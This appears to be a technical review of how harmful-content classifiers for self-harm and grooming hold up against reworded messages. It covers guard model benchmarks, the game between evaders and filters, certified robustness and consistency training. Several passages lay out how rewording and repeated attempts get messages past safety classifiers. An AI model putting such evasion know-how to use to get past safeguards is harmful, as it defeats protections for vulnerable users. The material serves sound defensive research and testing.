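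The evidence that indirect speech hinders detection is stronger than the evidence that unknown words do. Unknown words made up 26.7% of the police chats and 20.7% of the victim chats, yet the models did slightly better overall on the police chats. The models also scored higher on severe excerpts than on significant ones, so part of the problem may be that "significant", the middle category, is hard to tell from its neighbours. Every excerpt came from a grooming conversation, so the study can't show how many harmless chats the models would have flagged.

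In a companion study, *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) trained a similar model to predict the number of strategies directly. The model's mean squared error was 1.2 to 1.9 on moderate excerpts and 6.6 to 9.1 on severe ones. The root mean squared errors, which indicate the typical size of a miss, were therefore a little over one strategy and about three. The researchers read the severe excerpts with large errors and found that many looked innocuous.

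Some of this gap would appear even without indirect language. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts close to the average when the right score is uncertain, so its largest errors fall on the rarest and most extreme cases. Whatever the cause, it is a problem if a classifier gives low scores to the most serious conversations, and a groomer who avoids explicit language would make it worse.

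Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect self-harm posts from the internal activations of four small language models. On one set of 400 social media posts, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.70 and 0.82. An area of 0.80 means that a random harmless post scores higher than a random self-harm post one time in five. On a second set of 600 posts, the area was between 0.92 and 0.97. They attribute the difference partly to figurative language in the first set and cleaner labels in the second. A high score on one data set is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will handle figurative posts.

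On the harder set, the misses were mostly posts that used figurative language, mentioned self-harm in a legal or news context, or referred to popular culture. The false alarms were mostly mental-health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. One would expect these errors if the classifiers relied on crisis vocabulary, though Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros give no counts for either kind.

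Whether an error counts as a miss or a false alarm can depend on the definition of harm. This study counted descriptions of another person's crisis as harmless, but Tuzhykov's audit counted third-party reports of harm in progress as harmful and found that the service missed many of them. A team needs to settle such cases before testing rewordings, or it won't be able to tell which flips are errors.

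### Plain and disguised requests in BELLS-O

Newer guard models have larger training sets and are built on better language models, but they still vary greatly in how well they detect self-harm content. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised guard models and general-purpose chatbots prompted to act as classifiers. The test on user requests used 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories and 300 harmless prompts, and left out borderline ones. The table gives recall for some of the 24 systems tested on user requests.

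| System | Self-harm | Harm to minors |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 87.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.2% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 92.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2% | 95.0% |
| Average of all 24 | 77.6% | 90.6% |

With 100 prompts in each category, each figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, but many of the gaps are much larger. The general-purpose models that scored low on self-harm requests did far better on chatbot replies about self-harm, where Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 89.0% of harmful replies and GPT-5.2 caught 95.2%. This is possibly because a short request can read as a call for help, which a model may not classify as harmful, whereas a reply that gives instructions is plainly harmful. If so, some of the low scores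 reflect different definitions of harm rather than errors in interpreting the message.

The high scores on harm to minors also need a caveat, because that category contains more machine-written prompts than most. Waibl and colleagues declined on ethical grounds to write prompts for it by hand. Across the whole test set, 20 of the 24 systems scored higher on machine-written prompts than on the others, though the median advantage was only 2.8 percentage points.

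Waibl and colleagues also found that a system can recognise the style of the model that wrote the test. Ministral 3B at first caught about 97% of harmful prompts, many of which came from a related Mistral model. After a different model paraphrased the 380 synthetic prompts, Ministral 3B caught 94%. No other system's score changed materially, which is further evidence that ordinary paraphrasing barely lowers average recall on plainly harmful requests.

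A separate part of the benchmark applied the same disguises to harmful and harmless requests. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 95.3% of the disguised harmful requests, more than any other system. It also flagged 81.9% of the disguised harmless requests, so it was mostly detecting the disguise. The specialised detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4% on the disguised harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for the general-purpose models.

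Newer or larger models in the same family mainly raised fewer false alarms and didn't reliably catch more harmful text. For example, GPT-5.4 had a false-positive rate of 12.5% and a recall of 86.4%, while the older GPT-5.2 had 15.9% and 90.5%. This difference looks more like a change of threshold than a better ability to detect disguised harm.

### Designing a sound test

Any test of rewording has to establish that the meaning survived, because a classifier is right to let a message through if it is no longer harmful. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make choices, used a stricter check than one small model can provide. The researchers used two judges, discarded any paraphrase that either judge rejected on any criterion, and then read 50 of the accepted paraphrases themselves. For self-harm or grooming, the people reading the sample would ideally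 include clinicians or investigators, because they need to judge whether the intended reader would still understand the message.

Testers should also compare classifiers at the same false-positive rate. They can set each classifier's threshold to flag, say, 1% of ordinary harmless messages, then measure how many reworded harmful messages it catches. Using the same threshold everywhere isn't enough, because it can produce different false-positive rates on different data. At a threshold of 0.5, Pereira and colleagues' file-path classifier wrongly flagged 3% of harmless Windows paths and 24% of harmless Linux paths. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut these rates to 0.5% and 2%. Because the classifier ranked unaltered paths well, Pereira and colleagues inferred that recall would still be high at strict thresholds. But altered paths have lower scores, so a stricter threshold would probably miss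 more of them.

The harmless messages in the test should include some that resemble harmful ones, such as survivors' accounts, peer support, news reports and fiction. Testers should reword these too, because if they reword only the harmful messages, a classifier that flags anything oddly written will appear to resist rewording. BELLS-O exposed this behaviour in Lakera Guard only because Waibl and colleagues had also disguised harmless requests.

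Overall recall can also hide a failure on the most serious messages. Suppose a test set has 900 messages about suicidal ideation and 100 about imminent self-harm. Before rewording, a classifier catches 828 of the first group and 90 of the second. After rewording, it still catches 828 of the first group but only 50 of the second. Its overall recall falls only from 91.8% to 87.8%, but its recall for imminent self-harm falls from 90% to 50%. Testers should therefore report recall and the number of test messages at each severity level.

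A fixed set of reworded messages is useful for comparing classifiers, or versions of one classifier, because each is tested on the same messages. The set becomes less informative once engineers have trained on it or used it to choose a threshold. It also can't show what happens when someone sees a message blocked and tries again. When Waibl and colleagues built their own disguised requests for BELLS-O, they left out prompts that software had optimised against a particular chatbot, because such prompts are tied to that chatbot. BELLS-O also has the second limit, because they didn't revise the requests in response to a classifier's verdicts. Their recall figures are therefore likely to be higher than a classifier would achieve against someone who adapts to it.

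Measuring how well a classifier withstands deliberate rewording requires an adaptive test, in which people or software revise each message in response to the classifier's verdicts. The result depends on how many attempts they make and whether they see a score, a yes-or-no verdict or nothing, so a report should state both. It should also list this result separately from the result on a fixed test set, because an average of the two would not show how the classifier performs in either situation.

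Child-safety teams have less freedom to build such tests. Pereira and colleagues note that the law restricts collecting and storing abuse images, which has left researchers with unrealistic substitutes or small data sets that authorities have checked. They chose file paths partly because a path is not a record of a crime and doesn't carry the same legal restrictions. Grooming researchers often use chats with decoys instead of children, and Bihani and Rayz's results differed between the two kinds of chat. Outside researchers may therefore have to rely on data that differ from real cases in features that matter, such as how indirectly an offender speaks to a child.

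### What test results can rule out

A classifier that catches 90% of reworded messages in such a test will still usually miss at least one of an evader's ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or 35%, and the evader succeeds 65% of the time. Halving the chance per attempt to 5% lowers the evader's success rate to 40%, but doubling the number of attempts to twenty brings it back to about 65%.

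If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing the classifier, at least one of ten attempts would pass 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. If 10% of messages passed however the sender worded them and the rest never passed, ten attempts would succeed no more often than one. An evader who learns from each failure, however, could do better than 65%. Testers need to record results for each original message, as well as for each rewording, to find out where a classifier falls in this range.

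The second calculation, for perfect scores, uses the same formula as the umbrella algorithm's minimum sample sizes. A classifier with a true miss rate of about 1% has a 5% chance of making no misses in 300 independent tests, so after a perfect score on 300 messages, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is still about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If inspection finds no changes of meaning in 50 paraphrases, for instance, up to about 6% of paraphrases could still be faulty.

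The rule applies to false alarms too. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but its true false-positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1%. With that rate, its 91% recall on self-harm, and the 0.05% prevalence used earlier, its precision would be about 4%.

A perfect test score guarantees little against repeated attempts to evade a classifier. A classifier with no misses in 300 tests could still have a miss rate of 1%, and at that rate someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

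The 300 tests must also be independent, which rewordings of the same message are not. One of the disguised sets in BELLS-O contains 8,233 harmful prompts, all derived from ten original requests. Waibl and colleagues widened their confidence intervals to allow for this, because treating the prompts as independent would make the results look far more precise than ten requests can justify.

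## Whether heavier weights on misses protect against rewording

A heavier weight on misses lowers the threshold for flagging a message, but this catches a reworded message only if its score is still above the new threshold. In the ideal case, a weight of w lowers the log-odds threshold by ln w, which is 3.0 for a weight of 20 and 4.6 for a weight of 100. The lower threshold helps against people who don't react to the classifier, but someone who keeps rewording can often get below it with one more change.

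### What the headroom buys

Suppose a classifier gives a harmful message log-odds of +4, or a 98% chance of being harmful, and rewording lowers this to −4, or 1.8%. An unweighted classifier with a threshold of 0 misses the reworded message. A classifier that weights misses more than about 55 times as heavily as false alarms still catches it, but also flags every harmless message that scores above −4 on the unweighted scale.

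Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which other messages score around −4. If the scores are calibrated on traffic without evasion, there are 55 harmless messages at that score for every harmful one, so an operator with a cost ratio of 20 should let them all through. If evaders then reword enough messages to triple the number of harmful ones there, and the number of harmless ones stays the same, there are only about 18 harmless messages for each harmful one, and the operator should flag them all. Evasion can therefore justify a lower threshold even if the cost ratio hasn't changed.

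The operator can check for evasion by having reviewers read a random 1,000 of the unflagged messages that score near −4. They would find about 18 harmful messages if there is no evasion and about 52 if there is.

Weighting misses more heavily fails when rewording lowers harmful messages' scores to the range where most harmless ones fall. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds up a number for each word, replacing both explicit terms lowered the message's score to −7.6. Catching it would take a weight of about 2,000 on misses, which would also cause the classifier to flag ordinary conversation.

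Evaders can also respond to the lower threshold. Suppose each change of wording lowers the log-odds by 4.5, as in that example, and the message starts at +4. One change gets it past an unweighted classifier. With a weight of 20 or 100, the evader needs two changes. The operator would need a weight of about 150 to force a third change and over 13,000 to force a fourth. Each extra change takes the evader about the same effort, but the operator has to multiply the weight by 90 to require it.

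Headroom does last for people in distress who speak indirectly, and against evaders who never learn whether the classifier flagged a message.

Some training methods, such as the vector-scaling loss, give harmful examples a wider margin as well as a lower threshold. The wider margin helps if the model represents a new phrasing similarly to the harmful examples it trained on. But neither a wider margin nor a heavier weight adds information about phrasings the model represents as harmless, which evaders have reason to look for.

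### Evasion as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner loses from both misses and false alarms. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change, for example because a heavily altered advertisement sells less.

The filter adds up log-odds for each word, and the spammer has to close the gap between the message's log-odds and the threshold. Let B be the value to the spammer of getting the message through, and let m be the largest drop in log-odds that one unit of cost can buy. The spammer leaves the message alone if

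B × m < gap

For a message at +4, a weight of w makes the gap 4 + ln w. Suppose m is 1. If getting through is worth 5 units to the sender, a weight of 3 makes evasion pointless. If it is worth 20, deterring the sender with certainty takes a weight of almost 9 million. Heavier weights can therefore deter people who have little to gain or who can't change much without confusing the reader, but they do little against determined evaders.

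Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails. Their software disguised spam by replacing up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. They set the penalty for a missed spam email at 1 and the penalty for filtering a legitimate one at 10, 100 or 1,000. The table shows how many of the 481 spam emails got through.

| Penalty for a false alarm | No evasion | Synonyms | Synonyms, evasion-aware filter |
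|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 408 | 164 |
| 100 | 124 | 413 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 414 | 229 |

Lowering the penalty for false positives from 1,000 to 10 lowers the log-odds threshold by 4.5, as much as multiplying the weight on misses by 91 would. The lower threshold caught 71 more spam emails when the spammer did not try to evade the filter, but only 6 more when the spammer could respond to it by substituting synonyms.

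The experiment is limited evidence about harmful content. All three settings weight a false alarm more heavily than a miss, so none has the heavy weights on misses that a child-safety team might use. The software also used exact details of how the filter worked, and the filter was much simpler than a modern guard model.

The evasion-aware filter did better because it also calculated how likely each email was to be a disguised version of spam. This required knowing which changes the spammer could make and what they cost. It also made the filter less likely to flag some openly spam-like emails, on the assumption that a spammer would have disguised them. That assumption would be dangerous in a self-harm classifier, because many people in crisis write openly and the classifier could fail to flag their messages because they are explicit.

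In a repeated version of the game, the spammer could only add innocent words, and each side adapted to the other's last move. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that had stopped working as a disguise became useful again after the spammer abandoned them and the filter retrained on newer spam. A moderation team could reduce this problem by keeping old evasions in its training data.

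### Putting costs into robustness

Classifiers can instead be trained and tested directly for resistance to evasion, with the costs applied to successful evasions. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) does this for small image classifiers. It assumes that an attacker can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, ε. A certificate is a proof that no such change can give an image a particular wrong label.

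They define two measures. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images, among the classes where an error would be costly, that lack a certificate against at least one costly label. The robust cost also counts how costly each label is:

robust cost = (1/N) × Σ (cost of each wrong label that the certificates don't rule out)

The sum runs over the N images for which some error is costly. For a content classifier, the only costly error in this sense would be labelling a harmful message harmless, because evaders gain nothing from having a harmless message labelled harmful.

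Training penalises weak certificates in proportion to the cost of the error they should prevent. With this penalty, 1.0% of handwritten fours lacked a certificate against being labelled nine, compared with 10.1% for a network that treated all errors alike. The ordinary error rate was also slightly lower, at 3.0% rather than 3.4%. On CIFAR-10, the share of dog pictures without full certificates fell from 57.2% to 28.9%, although both networks mislabelled about three in ten images even without an attacker.

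Zhang and Evans also tested cost weighting without robustness training. The table shows the results on handwritten digits, where labelling a small digit as a much larger one had the highest cost.

| Training method | Error rate | Cost of ordinary errors | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Cost-weighted | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
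| Cost-sensitive robust | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Cost weighting reduced the cost of ordinary errors by 70% but left the robust cost at 85.197, the highest value possible with these costs and test images. Neither network had a certificate for any image against any wrong label, so weighting alone provides no guarantee of robustness. A missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack would succeed, however, and the weighted network could have been somewhat harder to fool even though its robust cost was the same.

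### Certificates for larger networks

Zhang and Evans's method is too slow for large networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, used a more scalable method. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common label. If that label is correct, no costly error is possible within a distance of

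radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the share of votes for the winning label, p_B is the share for the most common costly label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution.

Suppose a message about imminent self-harm gets 60% of the votes for "imminent", 35% for "ideation" and 5% for "harmless", and σ is 0.5. The standard certificate, which guards against any change of label, has a radius of 0.16. If only a "harmless" label counts as a costly error, the radius is 0.47. With just two labels, harmful and harmless, the two radii are equal because there is only one possible error, so any improvement has to come from training.

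On photographs of skin lesions, Xin and colleagues weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. They trained one classifier to increase the certified radius directly, with more emphasis on the heavily weighted errors. Its recall (the share of malignant lesions it caught) was 41.3% and its precision 52.0%, compared with 15.0% and 51.0% for standard smoothing. Reweighting the standard method raised recall to 20.0% but lowered precision to 38.0%.

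### Certifying only the harmful class

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a network for cases where attackers want to escape only one class. The network certifies robustness only for inputs it flags.

The network applies a simple transformation φ to the input and then a convex function g, and flags the input if the result is positive. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slope at one point limits how fast the score can fall in any direction. This gives a certificate that takes a single formula to compute:

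r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (L × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖)

The numerator is the score. L is the largest factor by which φ can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the last term is the size of the slope, measured in the way that matches the chosen distance. No change smaller than r(x) can stop the network from flagging the input.

Lowering the threshold by ln w adds ln w to the numerator, which turns the headroom into a certified distance. If the score is 4, the slope is 2 and L is 1, the radius is 2.0 without a weight and 3.5 with a weight of 20. If further training multiplies all the scores by five, it also multiplies the slope by five. The unweighted radius is still 2.0, but the weight now adds only 0.3 instead of 1.5. The same headroom in log-odds therefore protects against a smaller change when the classifier is more sensitive to its input.

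Pfrommer and colleagues tested the network on malware files, where the certificate gives the number of bytes an attacker could alter without escaping detection. These certified radii were about 100 times those of randomized smoothing, and each took about 3 milliseconds to compute, compared with nearly two minutes for smoothing. The certificates still have limited practical use because an attacker can change many bytes by rearranging unrelated instructions, which barely affects what the program does.

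### What robust training costs harmless text

Adversarial training is a way to train for robustness without certificates. It looks for the small change to each training example that most increases the loss, and trains the model on the altered example. It also changes the effect of weighting the loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, trained networks on two classes from CIFAR-10, one with 5,000 images and the other with 50. They gave the rare class up to 200 times the weight of the common one.

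Under ordinary training, even a large weight on the rare class only slightly reduced accuracy on the common class. Under adversarial training, the same weights caused a severe trade-off. With horses as the rare class and cats as the common one, raising the weight from 1 to 150 had these approximate effects:

- Accuracy on unaltered horse pictures rose from 0% to 60%, and on adversarially altered ones from 0% to 50%.
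- Accuracy on unaltered cat pictures fell from 100% to 60%, and on adversarially altered ones from 100% to 50%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the network separates the classes. Adversarial training left the two classes mixed together, but ordinary training separated them well, which left the weight little to trade off. The effect of weights fades in large networks for the same reason.

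The effect of weighting depends on how much the classes overlap. Suppose each class follows a normal distribution on a line, with centres at −1 and +1, and one class is 100 times as common as the other. A weight of 100 on the rare class offsets this difference in frequency. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the weight raises the common class's error rate from 0.003% to 0.04%. If the standard deviation is 1, the weight raises the common class's error rate from 0.05% to 16% and lowers the rare class's from 90% to 16%.

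In moderation, most messages are harmless, so lower accuracy on the common class would mean more false alarms. If harmless messages were misclassified as often as the cat pictures, the classifier would flag about 400,000 of every million. That rate comes from one pair of image classes, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't predict how a text classifier would perform.

Xin and colleagues' later results are less discouraging. They combined smoothing with adversarial training and gave more weight to one sensitive class on CIFAR-10. The share of that class with a sufficient certificate rose from 27.1% to 53.5%, while overall accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 66.1%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the share rose from 59.5% to 68.9% and accuracy fell from 80.6% to 76.1%. These data sets are much more evenly balanced than 100 to 1, and Xin and colleagues tuned the weights. Reweighting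 can improve robustness, but the harm to other classes varies too much to assume that it will be small.

### Creating examples near costly errors

Engineers can also keep the ordinary loss and add training examples that target the costliest errors. In *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022) motivated this alternative to weights with an experiment on handwritten digits. They took a network that classified all its training images correctly and trained it further with a penalty on just one kind of error, such as labelling a four as a nine. They repeated this for all 90 possible kinds of error and saw no improvement.

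Their method starts from a correctly classified image and alters it step by step to make one costly wrong label more likely. It stops when the network gives the image that label or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps or the size of the change. The network then trains on both versions with the correct label, which pushes the decision boundary away from the class where an error would be costly. The training loss is

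loss on the original + λ × Σ (relative cost of the error × loss on the altered version)

where λ sets how much the altered images count. Too large a λ made results worse than no cost-sensitive training at all.

On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average cost per prediction from 5.49% to 4.20%, compared with 5.07% for a cost penalty in the loss. On photographs of pills, it halved the total cost of errors, from 36 to 18, without reducing accuracy, but that improvement comes from only two fewer dangerous errors, with assigned costs of 10 and 8.

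Chen and colleagues do not test evasion. They alter images only during training and assume that nobody is trying to fool the finished classifier. They prove that, with two classes, their method is equivalent to adding cost-weighted adversarial training to the ordinary loss. A classifier that only separates harmful from harmless text could therefore face the same trade-off as the cat and horse networks, though neither study tested this on text.

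### Why a paraphrase is not a small change

These image and malware methods protect against small numerical changes, but a paraphrase can replace every word in a message. Suppose a classifier represents a message by counting its words, and its certificate covers a total change of less than 5 in the counts. Replacing one word with another changes the total by 2, because one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The certificate therefore covers two replacements but not three, and a paraphrase of a long message can easily replace more words than that.

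An engineer could apply the same methods to a sentence embedding, where paraphrases tend to be closer together. For example, a feature-convex network on top of LionGuard 2's 3,072-number embedding could certify every flagged message against any small change in the embedding. But the certificate doesn't limit how far a paraphrase can move the embedding, and an evader benefits most from the paraphrases that move it furthest.

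Small changes can also reverse a message's meaning. Adding "not" can turn encouragement of self-harm into advice against it, yet a certificate based on the number of words changed would require the classifier to flag both. Larger certified distances can therefore increase false alarms on prevention and peer-support messages that closely resemble harmful ones.

Of these experiments, only Dalvi and colleagues' used text, which was spam. None varied the weight on misses in a child-safety or self-harm classifier and then measured evasion by rewording, so any conclusion about such classifiers is an inference. Because weighting leaves the ranking of messages unchanged in the ideal case, weighted and unweighted classifiers with the same false-positive rate should catch the same reworded messages. If the weighted one caught more, the weight would have changed what the model learned about the text,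 not just its decision threshold.

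## Training classifiers to judge meaning instead of wording

Engineers can also change what a classifier learns by choosing training examples that separate meaning from wording. Some methods train the classifier to give similar scores to messages that mean the same thing in different words. Others train it to distinguish messages that have nearly the same words but different meanings. Both approaches have improved test results, though the gains are sometimes smaller than the headline figures. A classifier that learns to ignore wording too thoroughly may miss a word that reverses a message's meaning.

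### Consistency training

Pinneri and Louizos, who measured how often paraphrases flip the verdicts of six guard models, also trained those models to be more consistent, without using human labels. As in their test, a small language model paraphrases each chatbot reply and discards paraphrases that change its meaning, and the guard model scores the rest. A rule then combines these scores into one target for the whole set, and training adjusts the guard model to reduce the average distance between its scores and that target.

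The target comes from the guard model's own scores, so the method can only extend what the model already detects. If the model flags most versions of a harmful text, it can learn to flag the rest, but if it scores every version as safe, the target will also be safe and training won't correct the error.

### How the target reflects the costs of errors

Suppose five paraphrases of a reply get safety scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90. The mean is 0.33 and the median is 0.20. Pinneri and Louizos instead use what they call a skew-aware rule, which converts the scores to log-odds and measures how lopsided they are:

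skewness = (Q3 + Q1 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, here −1.73, −1.39 and −0.85, which gives a skewness of about 0.2. A positive value means the scores stretch further upwards than downwards, so the rule sets the target at the 25th percentile, or 0.15. If the scores stretch further downwards, it uses the 75th percentile, and if they are roughly symmetric, it uses a percentile slightly below the median, such as the 40th.

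The purpose is to stop a few safe-looking paraphrases from raising the target. In this example, however, the score of 0.90 does not affect the skewness, because the formula uses only the quartiles. The target would still be 0.15 if the highest score were 0.31.

Using the average of paraphrase scores as the training target tends to make a guard model classify more texts as safe. If a flagged text has a safety score of 0.10, a paraphrase can score at most 0.10 lower but up to 0.90 higher, so the mean is usually above the original score. For texts classified as safe, the mean can fall below the original score, but the guard models rarely gave low scores to paraphrases of those texts. The software recalculates the target from the model's current scores throughout training, so a small bias can build up.

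In the experiments, averaging left some models with no confidently unsafe texts. It also reduced accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies with human safety labels, by 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. The median did about as badly, while the skew-aware rule raised accuracy by 2.8% and 2.4%. Averaging often produced the lowest flip rates, but a low flip rate doesn't show that a guard model judges meaning, since a model that labeled every text safe would have a flip rate of zero.

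Choosing a target percentile amounts to choosing a cost ratio, which is how many times worse it is to overestimate a text's safety than to underestimate it by the same amount. The median is the best target if the two errors are equally bad, and the 25th percentile is best if overestimating is three times as bad. For a ratio of 19, the best target is the 5th percentile, because 1/(1 + 19) is 0.05. Elkan's rule uses the same formula for the threshold.

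By this standard, the skew-aware rule isn't always cautious. For scores of 0.10, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, it would set the target at 0.85, above both the mean (0.67) and the median (0.80). The model rated the version scored 0.10 as unsafe, and training would raise that score toward the target. This is reasonable if the low score is a mistake, but a team mainly worried about missing harmful content might prefer a lower target.

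### Results of consistency training

Pinneri and Louizos report that average flip rates fell by 45% to 81% across the six models. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the models and barely changed for the smaller Granite Guardian.

These averages exaggerate the improvement because they give equal weight to the confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe groups, and texts can move between groups without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling alone cut the average across all six models from 36.1% to 21.1%. The table's first two results columns therefore split texts at the 0.5 threshold. The last column covers confidently safe texts rewritten in four styles not used in training. Each cell gives the flip rate before and after training.

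| Guard model | Flagged texts | Texts judged safe | Confidently safe texts, new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
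| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

For flagged texts, the flip rate fell by 15% to 54%. After training, each model still missed at least one paraphrase for a third to two-thirds of the texts it flagged. Flips from safe to unsafe became more common for five of the six models.

The trained models may simply flag more texts. For the smaller Llama Guard, the smallest numbers of flagged texts that fit the published percentages are 39 before training and 87 after. They are 43 and 79 for the smaller Granite Guardian, and 59 and 101 for the larger one. Multiples of these numbers would also fit, but if these are the actual counts, training roughly doubled the number of texts these models flag. Lowering the threshold would also have led to more flags and fewer missed paraphrases.

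Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gains in accuracy prove that training changed what the models had learned, because temperature scaling can't change accuracy. But moving the threshold can change accuracy, since a guard model that flags too little becomes more accurate if it flags more, even if it handles paraphrases no better. Comparing the models before and after training at the same false-positive rate would show whether the gains came only from a shifted threshold. Both ShieldGemma models also stayed below 50% accuracy, which is worse than giving every text the more common label.

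The claim that the gains carry over to new styles is only partly right. For confidently unsafe texts, flip rates in the new styles fell for all six models, from 84.8% to 27.3% for the smaller Llama Guard but only from 20.0% to 16.7% for the larger Granite Guardian. For confidently safe texts, they rose for both Llama Guards and the larger Granite Guardian. The larger Granite Guardian flagged at least one restyled version of about 80 more texts in every 1,000 confidently safe ones. Safe texts are far more common than harmful ones, so this increase could outweigh the gain on unsafe texts. For both ShieldGemmas and the smaller Granite Guardian, flip rates fell on both kinds of text.

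Operators would also need to recalibrate the scores after training. Calibration error fell from 28.3% to 18.5% for the smaller Llama Guard but rose from 4.7% to 8.9% for the smaller Granite Guardian.

### Rewriting only the harmful passage

Unlike consistency training, which changes the words and keeps the meaning, *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) turns harmful texts into counterfactuals, which are harmless but keep most of the original words. Several language models first have to agree on which passage of a text breaks the rules. A model then rewrites only that passage to comply with the policy. Finally, the system scores the new text and keeps it only if the verdict has changed to harmless.

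These pairs weaken the link between harm and words that appear in harmful texts only incidentally. Suppose an ordinary word appears in 30% of 1,000 harmful training texts and 3% of 10,000 harmless ones, perhaps because the harmful texts came from one forum. In a simple word-counting classifier, the word adds 2.3 to the log-odds of harm. If engineers add one compliant rewrite of each harmful text to the harmless set, and the rewrites keep the word, the word adds only 1.7. With five rewrites of each, it adds 0.9.

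Meisheri and colleagues tested the method on advertisements and toxic comments, and the area under the precision-recall curve rose by up to 6.3 points. The best proportion of counterfactuals depended on the task, so adding more didn't always help. A gain in this measure means the classifier ranks harmful texts higher, which changing the threshold could not do. The gain doesn't show how the classifier would perform against people who keep adapting.

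Evaders create a particular problem for this method because they may also change only the harmful passage. If every altered passage in the training data is harmless, the classifier could learn to treat any passage without the original wording as harmless. It could also learn to treat machine-written style as a sign of harmlessness, even though evaders can use language models too. Adding harmful texts that have been reworded without losing their meaning should reduce both risks, but this is an inference.

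The method also assumes that the harm is in a particular passage. Grooming conversations often contain no single message that breaks a rule, so there may be nothing to rewrite. When there is such a message, removing the harm helps child-safety teams because nobody has to produce new abusive text.

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a moderation system in which a language model takes real harmless content and writes summaries of variations on it, including some that would break a new policy. This lets a platform launch a policy before it has found any real violations. Because every harmful example in such a training set is synthetic and every harmless one is real, engineers would need to check that the classifier had learned the policy and not just how to tell synthetic examples from real ones.

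### Averaging over paraphrases in use

A platform can also paraphrase each message when it arrives. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write several paraphrases of a message. They score these along with the original and compare the average with the threshold. If an evader had sent the version with a safety score of 0.90 in the earlier example, and the model's paraphrases had received the other four scores, the average of 0.33 would still lead to a flag. Averaging helps here because it limits the influence of the one version the evader chose, although the mean is a poor target for training.

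Chai and colleagues prove that, with N paraphrases, the probability of a correct verdict is at least

1 − σ² / ((N + 1) × δ²)

where σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. If σ is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, nine paraphrases guarantee a correct verdict at least 78% of the time, and nineteen guarantee one 89% of the time. The proof treats the scores as independent and assumes that their expected value is on the correct side of the threshold. If the classifier doesn't recognise a meaning in most of its forms, extra paraphrases only make a miss more certain.

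They tested this approach on three data sets, covering hate speech, rumours and white supremacist posts. The table shows the share of altered posts from the rumour data that each system misclassified. Software altered the posts by changing characters, words, whole sentences or a mix of these.

| System | Rewritten sentences | Worst of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 39.7% | 63.4% |
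| BERT, after a language model cleans up the message | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| BERT, averaged over paraphrases | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Best earlier combination of five classifiers | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Five classifiers, averaged over paraphrases | 15.0% | 19.7% |

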